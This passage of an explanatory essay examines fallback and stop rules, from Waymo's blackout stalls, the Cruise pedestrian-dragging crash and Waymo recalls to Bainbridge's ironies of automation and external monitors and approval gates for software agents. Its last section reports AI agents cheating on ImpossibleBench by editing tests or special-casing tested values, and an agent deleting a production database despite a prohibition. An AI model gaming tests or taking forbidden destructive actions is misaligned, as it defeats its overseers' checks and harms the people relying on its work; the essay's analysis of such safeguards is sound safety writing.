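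As a hypothetical example, suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and its remote staff can answer 300 requests an hour. On an ordinary day each car makes one request every five hours, or 200 an hour across the fleet, and the staff keep up. In a blackout each car needs another answer after ten minutes of driving, so 300 answers an hour keep only 50 cars moving on average. The other 950 are stopped, and each waits more than three hours for an answer.

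To keep the whole fleet moving, the company would need 20 times as many staff, or cars that request help one-twentieth as often. Staffing for an average day assumes that cars need help at different times, but in a blackout many need it at once. Similarly, a single cause disabled both Ariane 5's main unit and its backup.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considers other possible causes. Remote workers might have lost contact with the cars, or the cars might have rejected the workers' suggestions. A company might also manage its queue of requests for help badly, which can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so the order in which staff freed them could matter.

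Smith also questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane has reached a minimal risk condition, and he has argued for years that the standard should set a minimum for what counts as one. He thinks a system arguably belongs at level 3 if it simply pauses in traffic where a human driver wouldn't, because it depends on a person to get it out of danger.

Waymo temporarily suspended its service, told its cars to pull over and returned them to depots in waves. It said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution, when its fleet was smaller, and would now give its cars information about power failures so that they could navigate "more decisively". This seems reasonable for dark signals, given how many the cars had already passed. But the cars would also stop for confirmation less often, and whether that is safe depends on how many of the requests had prevented a mistake, a number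 Waymo did not publish.

California has since given officials a way to intervene from outside. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* reports that emergency officials can direct a company's fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes. An order to leave does little good, however, if the cars are stuck behind one another. The rules also set new standards for remote staff, according to Sierra Daily News.

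### The Cruise crash

Moving out of the way has risks too. On 2 October 2023, also in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. The robotaxi braked but hit her, and then stopped.

Cruise's software wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, then tried to move the car out of traffic while the woman was still underneath. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) found that the car dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) and reached about 7 mph. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Bloomfield and Rushby think the company's poor initial response to the crash probably made this penalty more severe.

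In its November 2023 recall filing for 950 vehicles, Cruise said that its software could make a car pull over after a crash when the car should have stayed where it was. A rule to pull over usually reduces risk, because the roadside is usually safer than a live lane. But in this case the car had already stopped, and any further movement was dangerous.

A fallback can be as sensitive to a false assumption as the system it replaces. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of test cases would have included a pedestrian thrown under the wheels. A simpler rule, that a car must not move after hitting a person until someone has checked underneath, would have prevented the car from dragging the pedestrian without anyone having to anticipate this exact accident. The car would still have had to recognize that it might have hit a person.

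### Pressure to keep moving

A robotaxi company learns about unnecessary stops immediately, from blocked streets and angry passengers. Most wrong decisions to continue cause no crash, so they are much less visible. This gives developers a reason to make their cars stop less, and some of Waymo's recalls show how such changes can go wrong.

The clearest example involves school buses, for which US drivers generally have to stop when the red lights are flashing and the stop arm is out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping correctly sometimes set off again too early. Waymo had designed the cars to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. An update in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software in some cars calculated that they were in the bus's way, and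 they drove past it.

Waymo knew of 12 resulting traffic citations and no collisions. In November 2025 it installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles, so that avoiding an obstruction no longer took priority over staying stopped for a bus. But a year later, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reported that NHTSA was investigating whether the correction had worked. Most of the violations had happened after Waymo said the correction was in place.

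Closed freeway lanes have been a more persistent problem. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, says the software either failed to recognize a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The correction changed those priorities, improved recognition and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

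The incidents continued on 5 November, when three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day another car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were running a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that one officer had to swerve in front of the car to slow it down.

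On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. It called their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said earlier corrections had not ended the incursions. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The freeway filing lists eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a permanent correction and keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

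The other recall concerns junctions where police direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal reports that in one case a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily obstructed the officer, and a collision followed. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped. One remedy is to keep the car stopped until it has positive evidence that it may go, even if the reason for stopping disappears from view. But the same rule would leave more cars waiting for confirmation in a blackout.

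None of these documents links the freeway incidents to the changes Waymo made after the blackout. In some of the incidents, the car failed to recognize what was there, which could also have happened with a car that had no reluctance to stop. Stopping suddenly on a freeway is also dangerous, so a developer can't solve the problem by making every car stop at the first sign of uncertainty. Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers over its driverless mileage. Its cars can be safer than human drivers on average and still be unreliable around closed lanes, where workers on foot depend on traffic staying out.

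### The person who takes over

Many designs hand control to a person as the last step. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this fallback is weaker than it looks. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest, often the hardest, to people. The operator then has to handle a rare emergency with skills that have faded from lack of use.

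People are also bad at watching a reliable machine. Bainbridge cites research showing that even motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. In the Uber crash, the employee who was supposed to supervise the car was looking at a phone.

An operator who does notice a problem still needs to understand it. Bainbridge observed that workers in some factories arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency doesn't have that time. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

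Remote assistance for robotaxis avoids some of these difficulties. The worker doesn't have to watch a car that is driving normally, and has time to look at the cameras and decide if the car has stopped somewhere safe. But if it has stopped in a junction or has a person underneath it, a slow or mistaken answer can do harm, so how well the handover works depends on the state in which the car waits.

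### Stops for software agents

A monitor for a software agent usually has an easier fallback than one for a car, because not sending an email or a payment is normally safe. The monitor can be a conventional program that sits between the agent and its tools. For an agent that pays invoices, the program might allow a payment only if the supplier is on an approved list, the currency is one the company uses and the amount is below a limit. It would hold any other payment for a clerk.

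Nothing the agent writes can override such a check, whereas an instruction in its prompt is only one influence on what it does. The company whose agent deleted its production database in July 2025 had prohibited the action, but evidently nothing outside the agent enforced the prohibition. The check has the same weakness as a monitor on a car, though. It would pass the Canadian invoice that the agent had misread as American if the supplier, the currency and the amount were all acceptable.

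Besides using a monitor to stop an agent from outside, developers can give the agent an approved way to stop by itself. ImpossibleBench, the set of programming tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, is a good test of this. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made the tasks by altering the tests in existing benchmarks. For example, the instructions might ask for a function that adds up a list of prices, while the test expects a total that is one too high. Some agents cheated by editing the tests, and others wrote code that treated the tested values as a special case.

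Giving GPT-5 the option to flag a task for a person cut its cheating from 54% to 9%. The model was the same, so much of the cheating depended on the choices available to it. The effect is larger than most attempts to improve a model's judgement have achieved, and the option takes little effort to add.

Even with the option to flag a task, GPT-5 cheated on about one task in eleven. Because every task was impossible, the figures don't show how often it would flag a task it could have finished. The option also has to work, unlike the abort command that had no effect in Anthropic's test. And someone has to read the flags, since an agent that gets no reply may wait indefinitely or resume looking for a way around the problem.

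Developers can require a person's approval for irreversible actions, even when the agent reports no difficulty. This covers cases in which the agent is confidently wrong and so won't use a voluntary exit. In AISI's tests, a human reviewer blocked the most serious attempt this way.

Approval works best when few actions need it. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which 200 are irreversible, and each check takes a minute. Checking every action would take about 167 hours a day, while checking only the irreversible ones would take a little over three. A reviewer who gets fewer requests is also less likely to approve them without reading them.

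The company can shorten the list further by making more actions reversible. If the bank holds each payment until the next morning, a clerk can cancel a wrong one before then. The company can also archive deleted files for a month before erasing them. The agent can then keep working while it waits for an answer, unlike a robotaxi in the middle of a junction.
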